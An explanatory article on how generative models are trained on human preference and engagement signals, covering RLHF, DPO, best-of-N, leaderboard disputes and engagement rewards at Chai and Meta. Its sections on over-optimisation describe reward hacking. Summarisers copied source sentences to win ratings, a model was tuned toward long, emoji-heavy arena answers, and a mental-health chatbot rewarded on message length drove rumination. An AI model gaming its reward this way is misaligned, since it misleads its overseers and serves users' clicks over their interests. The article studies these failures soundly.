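# Training generative models on user preference and engagement: what the objectives measure and what they do to creative output

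## How human ratings become a training objective

A generative model produces new text, images or music after training on a large collection of existing work. Developers often adjust the model further by rewarding outputs that people seem to like. They use two kinds of evidence for this. Preference data record which of two or more outputs a person chose for the same request. Engagement signals record behaviour, such as continuing a chat, reacting with an emoji or coming back the next week. People disagree about whether these rewards narrow or distort creative work, and much of the disagreement depends on exactly what the training computes.

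### Imitation, and where it runs out

Training begins with imitation. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Generative AI*, define a generative model as one that can mimic the unknown distribution behind its dataset, so that its samples look as if they came from the same source. A language model does this by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers call this stage pretraining and the resulting model a base model. Given a request for a poem, a base model continues the text the way similar pages tend to, which might produce a good poem, a bad poem, or a forum thread about how to write poems.

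Predicting the next token of a webpage and following a user's instructions are different objectives, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Direct Preference Optimization*. If half of all people believe some falsehood, a good model of human text should learn that the belief is common, but nobody wants it to assert the falsehood in half of its answers on the subject.

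Post-training is everything done after pretraining to shape how the model responds. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example responses and the model trains to imitate them. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts (requests to the model) for this step. Like pretraining, SFT trains the model to imitate text, but the text is better chosen, and people must be able to write the examples.

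For mathematics or code, developers can sometimes skip the human examples and let a program check the answer, but a poem has no single correct answer to check. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one from ChatGPT, and asks which is better. One rhymes in neat couplets, and the other rhymes irregularly and uses the goldfish's three-second memory, but neither is wrong. Such open-ended requests are common. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts that Ouyang and colleagues collected, mostly from OpenAI's customers, while classification and question answering made up roughly 18%.

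When a task has no answer key, human judgement can take its place, on the assumption that judging an output is easier than making one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, aimed their method at tasks where a person can recognise the desired result without being able to demonstrate it. They asked people to compare results instead of scoring them. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) did the same in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, having found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores.

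### Fitting a reward model

The model produces two outputs for the same prompt, a person picks one, and the developers store the prompt, the winner and the loser. Ouyang and colleagues sped this up by having labellers rank four to nine outputs at a time, with a ranking of nine yielding 36 pairs.

People are far too slow and expensive to score every output during training. Developers therefore train a second network, the reward model, to predict people's choices. Its input is a prompt and an output, and its result is a single number, r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects those numbers to choices:

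P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A reward gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) ≈ 0.73, so people should choose the higher-scoring output 73% of the time. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points between two players is used to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

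Predictions depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes none of them. A reward of 4 means only that these judges are somewhat more likely to choose that output than one with a reward of 3, not that the output is good in any absolute sense.

Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, training reduces a quantity called the loss, −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)). The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner 1 point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point below. The higher loss leads to a larger correction.

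All this assumes that people choose roughly as the formula predicts. Christiano and colleagues had to adjust the formula to include a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people make mistakes at a steady rate even when one option is clearly better. Reward models also have modest accuracy. Those that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted the choices of the labellers whose ratings they were trained on about 72% of the time, close to the 73% rate at which those labellers agreed with one another.

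### Training the generator on the score

The final step trains the generator by reinforcement learning. The generator produces an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the generator's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. When the reward model has been trained on human choices, the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

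Left at that, it goes wrong quickly. Ziegler and colleagues note that chasing a score for positive sentiment with no constraint would produce incoherent text. The standard objective therefore has a second term:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the output, π the generator in training, and π_ref a frozen reference model, normally the one produced by SFT. E is the average over prompts and the generator's own outputs. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the generator has moved from the reference model. It is computed by dividing each output's probability under the generator by its probability under the reference model, taking the natural logarithm, and averaging over the generator's outputs. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and is measured in nats. The weight β sets how much each nat subtracts from the objective.

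Ziegler and colleagues used this penalty for three reasons. It discourages the generator from putting all its probability on a narrow set of outputs, and it keeps the outputs close to the kind the reward model was trained on. It also helped define their story-writing tasks, because the labellers judged only style and the penalty had to preserve coherence and relevance. Rafailov and colleagues likewise describe it as a guard against mode collapse, in which a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical answers although many would be acceptable.

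The objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Each output's new probability is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(r/β), then divided by the total Z(x) so that the probabilities again sum to 1. On this account, preference training only reweights the reference model's outputs, so an output with zero probability under that model keeps zero probability, whatever its reward.

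The weight β controls how strong the reweighting is. When β is large, the multipliers are all close to 1 and the generator stays close to the reference. As β shrinks, modest differences in reward produce huge differences in probability, until nearly all the probability is on the few highest-scoring outputs. Halving β squares the factor by which a higher-scoring output's probability rises relative to a lower-scoring one's.

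Reinforcement learning only approaches this ideal solution, because Z(x) sums over every possible output and nobody can compute it for real text. Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap between the trained model and the ideal after two million training samples, and longer training closed most of it.

### Two shortcuts: DPO and best of N

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that one can run the solution backwards. If π* is the best generator for some reward, then that reward must be

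r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the term nobody can compute, but it is the same for both outputs in a pair. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so Z(x) cancels. What remains expresses the probability of a human choice in terms of the generator itself, and developers can fit that expression straight to the recorded pairs. This is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its loss for each pair is

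−log σ(β log(π(winner) / π_ref(winner)) − β log(π(loser) / π_ref(loser)))

Each update raises the probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one, with a stronger push on pairs that the generator currently ranks in the wrong order. Without this weighting, the language model could degenerate. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits with making the method much simpler to implement and more stable. DPO and RLHF with a KL penalty have the same target solution, but finite data and imperfect training can lead them to different results.

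The simplest way to use a reward model is to generate N outputs for a prompt, score them all, and show the user the highest-scoring one. This method, called rejection sampling or best of N, doesn't change the generator, but it does change the distribution of outputs users see. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses an exact formula for the KL divergence between this distribution and the original model's: log N − (N − 1)/N. The divergence is 0.64 nats for best of 4 and about 5.9 for best of 1,000. The drawback is that the model must generate N outputs for every one shown.

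### The first systems

The 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues used simulated robots and Atari games, not text. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. About an hour of this feedback was enough to train behaviours such as a backflip, for which the researchers saw no obvious way to write a reward by hand.

In the same year, *Improving image generative models with human interactions* (Lampinen, So and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to pictures, and to behaviour instead of choices. The generator made small landscapes of mountains and coasts. A second network predicted each picture's "positive interaction rate", which could stand for star ratings, clicks, shares or time on a page, and the generator was then trained to raise that prediction. Lampinen and colleagues suggested that music could work the same way, with skipped songs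 as a negative signal. But no real users took part. Simple computed measures, such as how red a picture was, replaced their responses, so the experiment is evidence that the training method works but provides little evidence about people. They also reported that the tuned generator often produced fewer kinds of picture, which they attributed to the heavy weight they had given the predicted rate.

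Developers usually test such a system on real people with an A/B test, a live experiment in which they randomly assign users to different versions of a product and compare what the users do. Lambert applies the term to a ChatGPT screen that shows one user two answers side by side, but that screen collects preference data, because the same user sees both answers and picks one.

Ziegler and colleagues applied preference training to a version of GPT-2, a pretrained language model, and their first human-judged task was continuing passages of fiction. Labellers read a passage from a book, saw four continuations, and picked the most cheerful or, in a separate run, the most vividly descriptive. After the model was tuned on 5,000 such choices, labellers preferred its continuations to the original's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. In one printed example, three characters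 walk up to the counter of a police station, and in all three sampled continuations from the cheerful model someone smiles at them. Three samples are weak evidence, and the model was trained to be cheerful, but they illustrate the kind of text the reward encouraged.

Ouyang and colleagues then applied the full sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning to GPT-3, using ordinary customer requests, and named the result InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the largest version to plain GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

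### When the score stops tracking the goal

A reward model only estimates human preferences, so optimising against it favours the outputs that it overrates. Over-optimisation means raising the reward model's score past the point where the quality it estimates stops improving. Gao and colleagues measured this by using one large reward model in place of human raters and training smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimised against a small model's score, the large model's score rose at first and then fell, under both reinforcement learning and best-of-N sampling. In their experiments, the KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping early. It did not improve the large model's score at a given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

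*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the overoptimization curve found in reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods. The study used GPT-4's judgments in place of human ones.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) relates how far a model can usefully be optimised to the amount of preference data. In its analysis, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence in nats. Once K passes roughly log M, the data no longer support further optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons therefore extend the useful range of K by only about 2.3 nats. The formula closely fitted the paper's experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons. Those experiments used a large reward model as the judge, so they measure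 the gap between a small scorer and a large one and don't show whether the large one has good taste.

Reward hacking means scoring well through a feature that correlates with reward but is not what the designers wanted. Aouad and colleagues treat it as another name for over-optimisation, but the two are worth distinguishing because reward hacking can happen even when the reward model predicts its judges accurately. Ziegler and colleagues found an example when they trained models to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The tuned models copied 98% of the sentences in their news summaries, and 71% in their post summaries, whole from the source. Labellers preferred these summaries to ones written by people 84% of the time for news and 96% for posts, and they preferred the source's first three sentences, copied unchanged, to the models' summaries.

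The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. A copied sentence is usually accurate, and checking for copying is quick. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the quality their labellers were assessing differed from the quality they wanted. More comparisons from the same labellers, working the same way, would presumably have strengthened the model's tendency to copy.

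## Preference: what a choice between two outputs measures

A recorded preference is one person's choice between the outputs shown, made under particular instructions and in the time allowed. Reward models and DPO both learn from these records, which are easy to overinterpret. Suppose a woman asks for a wedding toast, sees two and picks the second. She may think both are bad, so her choice doesn't show that she likes the one she picked. She may have skimmed them, and reading them aloud might change her mind, so her choice may not be a considered judgement. It also shows little about what she wants from toasts in general.

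The outputs people judge also limit what a model can learn from their judgements. In *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict people's scores for pictures from early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The model gave most pictures from newer generators the top score and barely distinguished between them. Models they trained on comparisons instead of scores performed better on the newer pictures.

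The rating scale also affects what a choice measures. Lambert describes a five-point scale that lets people declare a tie, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work on Claude that makes them favor one output. Both scales record how strongly someone prefers the winner, but nearly all developers discard that information before training and keep only which output was "chosen" and which was "rejected".

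### Who chooses, and what they are asked

Developers determine much of the objective when they choose whom to ask and what to ask them, so the preferences they train on are partly the developers' own. According to Lambert, paid annotators follow detailed written instructions that the developer and a data vendor agree on for each task, and outsiders normally never see them. OpenAI made an exception for InstructGPT and published several pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were. Developers also choose which data to keep. In a typical contract of about $500,000, the developer discards much of the first batches while the goals and methods are still changing.

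Annotators also judge answers to other people's requests, whose purposes they can only guess. An annotator comparing two short stories doesn't know whether the person who asked wanted to read one to a child or submit it to a magazine. Lambert also lists as open questions whether annotators follow the instructions or their own values, and whether the choices they make at work carry over to the people who use the product.

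The public website LMArena, which opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena, reverses most of these conditions. A visitor types any request, reads answers from two anonymous models, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site then fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes, much as developers fit a reward model, but it scores models instead of single outputs. Visitors judge answers to their own requests, but they have no guidelines and nobody checks that they read to the end. In June 2026 Arena reported a total of more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly users.

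A large number of votes doesn't make every ranking secure. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes how researchers at MIT and IBM changed which model came first by removing two of 57,477 votes, both of which the leader had lost to a much weaker model. The two models that swapped places were versions of GPT-4, so the result mostly shows that a ranking can't separate models that are nearly equal. On MT-bench, the researchers had to remove 92 of 3,355 judgements, or 2.7%, to change the leader. They attribute this greater stability to the test's 80 carefully written questions and expert annotators.

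Researchers have often collected image preferences from people who were making pictures for themselves. The Pick-a-Pic dataset came from a web application in which people typed their own prompts and picked between two generated pictures. The first Human Preference Score (HPS) dataset drew on similar choices from a Discord community. Its successor, HPSv2, used hired annotators instead and contains about 798,000 comparisons.

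A bystander can tell whether a generated clip looks good, but only the person who wrote the prompt knows whether it matches what they had in mind. That person also has a reason to look at it carefully. People used to request clips for Arena's video rankings on a public Discord server, where others could vote on them, so the site kept a separate ranking based only on votes by the person who wrote the prompt. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), that arrangement ended in March 2026, after which only the prompt's author could vote.

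### Agreement, and what an average hides

Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other 73% of the time, compared with 50% for coin-flipping. Agreement about images looks lower. On the test set of ImageReward, a collection of about 137,000 image pairs, a single person's choices matched the recorded preferences 65.3% of the time, a figure that Gambashidze and colleagues take from the HPSv2 work. Their own best model reached 67.4%. It is slightly better than a person at predicting the dataset's labels, the task they trained it for, but that doesn't make it a better judge of pictures.

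An agreement rate can't show why people disagree. Suppose all annotators share one taste but make mistakes, picking the better output 84% of the time. Two of them will agree on 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 73% of pairs. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, but on each pair 84% of people prefer one output and 16% the other. Two people chosen at random will also agree 73% of the time. Collecting more votes averages out the mistakes in the first case, but in the second, where tastes really differ, it only gives a more precise estimate of the split. Asking the same people twice would help to separate the two cases, but most preference records contain only one answer per person for each pair.

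Researchers sometimes treat disagreement as noise. For one of their tests, Gambashidze and colleagues kept only image pairs with more than 15 votes, at least 80% of them for the same image. This filter makes sense for checking a model against clear answers, but it removes the pairs on which tastes differ most. High accuracy on the remaining pairs is therefore no evidence that a model can handle contested ones.

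A single reward fitted to annotators with different tastes can describe a mild preference that none of them has. If 70 of every 100 annotators prefer rhymed poems, 30 prefer free verse, and each picks the kind they prefer nine times out of ten, the rhymed poem wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.66/0.34) ≈ 0.663 in favour of rhyme. But the larger group's choices correspond to a gap of about 2.2 in favour of rhyme, and the smaller group's to a gap of about 2.2 against it.

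Training can then turn the mild preference into a near-total one. If a reference model writes rhymed and free verse equally often, the ideal solution with β = 1 multiplies the odds of rhyme by exp(0.663), so 66% of the poems rhyme, which reproduces the split in the votes. With β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds by exp(6.63), roughly 760. People who like free verse then get about one such poem in 760 requests, although they supplied 30% of the choices.

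The fit in this example is sound, and more data from the same people wouldn't change the result. The reward depends on the prompt, so a user who asks for free verse can still get it if the annotators respected such requests. The problem arises when prompts leave the form open, as they often do in creative work.

A choice between two outputs also doesn't record how strongly someone prefers one. If the 30 detested rhyme and the 70 barely cared, but everyone made the same choices as before, the records would be identical.

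A single score also can't represent some ordinary patterns of taste. Ann ranks three poems A, B, C; Ben ranks them B, C, A; and Cal ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. No three scores can reproduce this cycle. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three poems the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, where the actual split is two to one. Lambert connects such difficulties to the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1950 theorem that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings satisfies a short list of basic fairness conditions. Developers still have to choose how to combine rankings, even if they do so by default.

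### Length, formatting and the Llama 4 episode

Some disagreements are about taste, but some choices seem to depend on features that have little to do with quality. In Lambert's example, one answer is "Paris" and another adds that the city has been the capital since 987 and is home to the Eiffel Tower. The annotator prefers the longer one. Perhaps the extra facts were welcome, or more text just looked like more effort. We can't tell which from the record. A confident tone raises the same difficulty, since someone who can't check a claim may judge it by how firmly it is stated. Lambert warns that such biases pass from the data into the model, and that over-optimisation amplifies them.

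In April 2025 Meta entered a special version of its language model Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that it came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. LMArena's operators then published more than 2,000 of its contests. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the model's answers in them as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons.

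The version that Meta released to the public lacked this style, and according to Neowin it ranked below rivals that were months old. Meta's launch announcement had credited the high score to "an experimental chat version". The operators replied that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

The gap between the two versions suggests that tuning for these voters can raise a model's rank a great deal. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from length and emoticons, because the versions may have differed in other ways.

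The site's main correction is style control. In its simplest form, it adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ · d)

Here s_A and s_B are the two models' scores, d is the difference between their answers in some feature, such as length, and γ is that feature's weight, estimated from the votes. Suppose γ · d is 0.2 because one answer is much longer. If the two models were equally strong, the longer answer would get 55% of the votes, and the formula would attribute the extra votes to length instead of to the model.

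Arena has since adjusted for other biases in the same way. In an experiment that began in March 2026, it turned a tenth of its ordinary chats into comparisons. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had just been talking to. Arena added a term for each bias.

Style control has three weaknesses. First, longer answers sometimes win because they contain more of what the user needed, so removing the whole effect of length can remove some of the effect of quality. Second, the right adjustment depends on the task. In August 2025 Arena stopped applying style control by default to its ranking of search-based models, after noticing that style affected votes differently there. Third, the correction changes the ranking but not the raw votes, so a developer who trains a reward model on those votes without a similar adjustment will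 still reward length.

### The dispute over the leaderboard

The Llama 4 episode concerned one company, but at the end of the same month Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site's rules favoured several large ones. They drew on records of about two million contests. They acknowledge in the paper that most of them worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

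Their main complaint was that companies could privately test several unreleased versions of a model, see the scores, and publish only the best. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. This is best-of-N selection applied to whole models. Every score contains some luck, so the highest of several tends to overstate the winner's strength, even when all the versions are identical.

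Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097.

Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical models overlap. They do, and so do those of the two different versions, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because selection inflates scores precisely when they are noisy. The disagreement about the size of the gain is more useful. The paper gives two inconsistent figures from its simulations, a gain of about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that the result depended on an arbitrary choice of how widely the versions' scores varied.

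Arena itself estimated that luck in private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks as new votes arrive. On the Elo scale, a model with an 11-point lead wins 51.6% of contests, compared with 64% for a 100-point lead. If that estimate is right, the luck matters mainly in close races. Choosing among versions that really differ can raise a score more, but then the winner is at least a model that these voters prefer.

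The two sides also disagreed about access. Arena said any developer could test privately and that it had published the policy in March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratory that had tested privately in the months they studied. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) had together received under 30%.

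This matters because the data can also be used for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's supervised fine-tuning from none to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The added data had limited benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as the judge, so the experiment can't show that human voters would see the same gain. It is still some evidence that a model can get much better at one set of requests without improving much on others.

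By late 2026 the site had changed some of this. Arena's policy as of April, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough votes arrive after release. A developer who launches a model early on the site must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, which addresses the Llama 4 problem fairly directly. But developers may still test many private versions and receive the scores in confidence. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every score, which it hasn't agreed to do.

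According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), the site began ranking models by factual accuracy as well as preference in July 2026. The same month it introduced AutoEval, which uses a reward model trained on past votes in place of human voters. A developer who tunes a model to do well on AutoEval would be optimising against that reward model, with the usual risk of over-optimisation.

In October, Arena reported training image generators on five million of its votes together with written criteria. One of the generators, FLUX.2-dev, rose to second place on Arena's own image leaderboard. Since the votes and the leaderboard come from the same site, the result shows that the method pleases Arena's voters, but it is weaker evidence that it pleases anyone else.

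### From choices to values

LMArena defended itself by saying it is positive when testing and data help models optimise for millions of people's preferences. This defence relies on a common and attractive argument that people choose what they value, so training on their choices gives them what they value. The argument depends on four premises, some more secure than others.

1. **In a comparison, people pick the output they value more.** This is often true, or true enough. Labellers agree well above chance, and it would be odd if their choices had nothing to do with quality. But guidelines, haste and formatting all affect choices as well. The copied summaries that won over the labellers of Ziegler and colleagues are one case. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1973, in work that Lambert cites, that choice and preference are different things. The evidence weakens this premise without overturning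 it.

2. **What people value during the comparison is what they value afterwards.** Lambert notes that preferences drift during and after labelling and depend on how someone frames the question, whereas developers collect a choice once and may train on it repeatedly. He also cites the economist Albert Hirschman, who pointed out that people have preferences about their own preferences. Someone may reach for the flattering biography every time and wish that she wanted the honest one. A comparison records what she reaches for.

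3. **One score can stand for the values of many people.** The usual support for a single score is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1947. If someone's preferences meet certain conditions, one of which rules out circles like the one above, a single utility function can represent them. Lambert thinks that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF. Even if they held for every individual, the theorem concerns one person's preferences and gives no rule for combining several people's. Of the four premises this one is in the worst shape where tastes differ, as the poetry example shows. It does far less harm where people mostly want the same thing, such as a summary without errors.

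4. **Outputs with a higher score contain more of what people chose for.** This holds for outputs that resemble the ones people compared, and it fails as training moves further away. Gao and colleagues found the turning point with simulated raters, and the image model that gave top marks to nearly every modern picture shows a related failure without any optimisation at all.

Despite these objections, people who resemble the original judges will probably choose the trained model's output more often than the old model's when they answer the same question about similar outputs. That may be most of what a developer wants for a factual summary. But it doesn't show whether those judges would want to read a poem again, or whether people with different tastes would want to read it at all.

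## Engagement: what users' behaviour measures

A developer with a live product can collect engagement signals from its users at almost no cost, such as a heart on a message, a long chat or a visit the following week. But the developer doesn't ask users what they think, so it has to guess what these signals mean.

### What developers record

| Signal | Typical definition | What can cause it besides a good output |
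|---|---|---|
| Reaction | The user taps a heart, a thumb or a number of stars | A habit of reacting at certain moments, such as goodbyes |
| Retry (a bad sign) | The user asks for a different reply to the same message | Curiosity about what else might come up |
| Continuation | The user writes again within ten minutes | A confusing answer that needs a follow-up |
| Conversation length | The average number of user messages per session | Boredom, or a task that takes longer than it should |
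| Return visit | The user is active again on some later day | Habit, or an email reminder |

Companies often care most about whether users come back. But unlike a heart, which is attached to one message, a return visit a month later may follow hundreds of messages, and no record shows which of them brought the person back. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, which describes work on the chatbot app Chai, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) define retention on day X as the share of users who are active X days after their first conversation. The usual target is day 30, so they had to keep each user on the same model for a month to measure it. Developers therefore tend to train on quicker signals and hope that these lead to return visits.

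Users also respond to things that have nothing to do with the output. When Irvine and colleagues delayed their chatbot's replies, conversations became 3% shorter with a one-second delay and 6% shorter with a two-second delay. An A/B test helps because it can keep everything except the model the same for both groups.

Some developers also classify what users write. Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, trained a model to predict 39 outcomes for users of Ash, a mental health support chatbot. Some are ordinary engagement signals, such as message length and return visits. Others record how the user treats the chatbot, such as thanking it or complaining. A third group covers signs of progress, such as gaining an insight or reporting that they acted on one. These are closest to the purpose of the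 conversation, but a classifier has to infer them from the user's messages.

### Viewers' likes and creators' choices

Developers could reward either preference or engagement with much the same result if people engaged most with the outputs they preferred. Khurana, Singla and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this with pictures in *Measuring and Improving Engagement of Text-to-Image Generation Models*. They collected 168 million tweets from about 10,000 company accounts and kept roughly 840,000 examples with pictures, along with the number of likes each received. They rescaled the likes within each account so that large brands wouldn't dominate.

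They then scored the pictures with five standard measures, three of which (PickScore, HPS and ImageReward) are reward models fitted to human preferences. All five correlated with likes at between 0.03 and 0.075, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The highest correlation accounts for about 0.6% of the variation in likes. For comparison, the researchers trained a model on random numbers instead of likes, and it reached a correlation of 0.06.

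Khurana and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference in who is judging, since the preference data come from people making pictures and the likes come from people looking at a brand's posts. That is probably part of the reason, but the test is also a little unfair to the preference scores. Developers fit these scores to choices between pictures made for the same prompt, so a difference in score between a picture of a sofa and one of a phone has no clear meaning. A picture of a new phone may also get likes because people want the phone.

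The researchers trained their own model, EngageNet, to predict likes from a picture, its description, the company that posted it and the date. Its predictions reached a correlation of 0.62 with actual likes, which fell to 0.45 without the company and date. Squaring these correlations shows that the model explains 38% of the variation in likes with that information and 20% without it, so about half of what it explains depends on who posted the picture and when. The remaining 20% is still far more than the preference scores captured.

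Khurana and colleagues then tried three ways of making generated pictures more engaging:

1. They replaced a picture's description with the most similar description of a well-liked picture, and gave that to the image generator as its prompt. They report an average gain of 12.4% in predicted engagement. That average includes a row for real photographs, and without it the mean gain across the 13 generators is about 10.5%.
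2. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, on well-liked pictures. Predicted engagement rose by 9 to 11%.
3. They trained the same generator by reinforcement learning with EngageNet's prediction as the reward. This gained only 3 to 4%.

Fine-tuning on well-liked pictures also lowered the generator's aesthetic score from about 5.2 to 4.8. In training, as in the original data, more engaging pictures were not necessarily better looking. The researchers noticed that the tuned generator had picked up persuasion techniques common in marketing, such as appeals to social identity. That is unsurprising after training on advertisements, but someone who wanted a plain photograph might not welcome it.

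The engagement figures for these methods are all likes predicted by EngageNet, not likes from live viewers. The version of EngageNet that scored the results had also been trained on the test pictures, so its correlation of 0.87 with real likes is weak evidence that it can score new pictures accurately.

Clicks on text show a similar gap, this time with real users. Nextdoor, a neighbourhood social network, emails posts to its members and used to take the first few words of each post as the subject line. In *Let AI Entertain You*, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023) tried having ChatGPT write the subject line instead. In their example, the old method produced "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get", cut off mid-sentence. ChatGPT's subject line made clear that the petition was about backyard chickens, but it got 56% as many clicks as the old one.

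Zeng and colleagues think ChatGPT's subject line read like marketing. It may also have been too informative, since a reader who already knows what the petition is about has less reason to open the email. They then trained a reward model on clicks and used it to choose between the two kinds of subject line. Sessions on the site rose by 1% and weekly active users by 0.4%.

### Rewarding the next message

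Chai's chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In 2023 Irvine and colleagues built a reward model for them, mostly without paid ratings. They took 50 million partial conversations and labelled each reply by what the user did next. Under one label, a reply was good if the user sent at least K more messages after it, so with K = 1 the user only had to answer. Under another, a reply was good unless the user pressed the retry button.

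The app then used best-of-N selection, with four replies per user message. The chatbot was GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Irvine and colleagues had fine-tuned it on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it bland.

They report conversations up to 70% longer and a rise of more than 30% in retention. GPT-J is very weak by current standards, and gains this large may be easier to achieve from a low starting point. The comparison between labels is more relevant to current models. In a 30-day test, rewarding continuation lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention by 12.1%. Rewarding the absence of a retry lengthened conversations by only 3.6%, but raised retention by 24.7%. A label that required both raised length by 16.8% and retention by 30.3%.

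So the label that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. This means the headline figures of 70% and 30% describe different systems, although the paper's abstract presents the 30% as a result of the 70%. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points each, so the order of the first two is likely but not certain.

One possible reason retries would be a better guide is that a retry points to one particular reply, while a conversation can end simply because the user has to go to dinner. People also keep writing when they are correcting a chatbot that has misunderstood them. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the retry rate fell by about 8% under all three labels, and rewarding the absence of retries reduced them no more than rewarding continuation did.

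Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the top rating, four stars, 84% of the time. A reward model trained to predict four-star ratings lengthened conversations by about 1%, which was within the margin of error. One trained to predict ratings of three stars or more lengthened them by 10%, so avoiding bad replies seems to have helped more than pursuing the best ones.

Zhu and colleagues tried to increase retention by training directly on return visits in simulated conversations, where a second model predicted whether the user would return. Rewarding predicted return visits produced less than half the gain in retention that they got from a weighted combination of 26 signals. Return visits hardly distinguished one possible reply from another, because a user is about equally likely to return the following week whichever reply they receive.

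Combining signals also avoided some side effects. Rewarding only the length of user messages produced rumination and more signs of distress, and it lowered predicted retention. Zhu and colleagues deployed a model trained on the combined signals, and it raised actual retention in a live A/B test.

### Rewarding a heart

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried rewarding Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, for a reaction to a single message. Users can hold a finger on a message and choose a heart. Only about one message in a thousand gets one, but the researchers chose this reaction because Meta has enough traffic to collect plenty of hearts, their meaning is clear, and people who gave them were more likely to return.

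Users counted as returning if they were active 8 to 14 days after their first day of use. Hearts were more strongly correlated with returning than thumbs-up were, after adjustment for factors such as the number of prompts a user sent on the first day. But someone who already enjoys the assistant may both give hearts and come back, so getting more hearts from the same person wouldn't necessarily make them more likely to return. The live test that followed measured hearts, so it doesn't settle whether increasing them brings more users back.

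The reward model predicted the chance that a reply would get a heart. It scored a reply with a heart above one without about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. But it was poor at separating factual replies from non-factual ones, and the replies it scored highest were often warm farewells.

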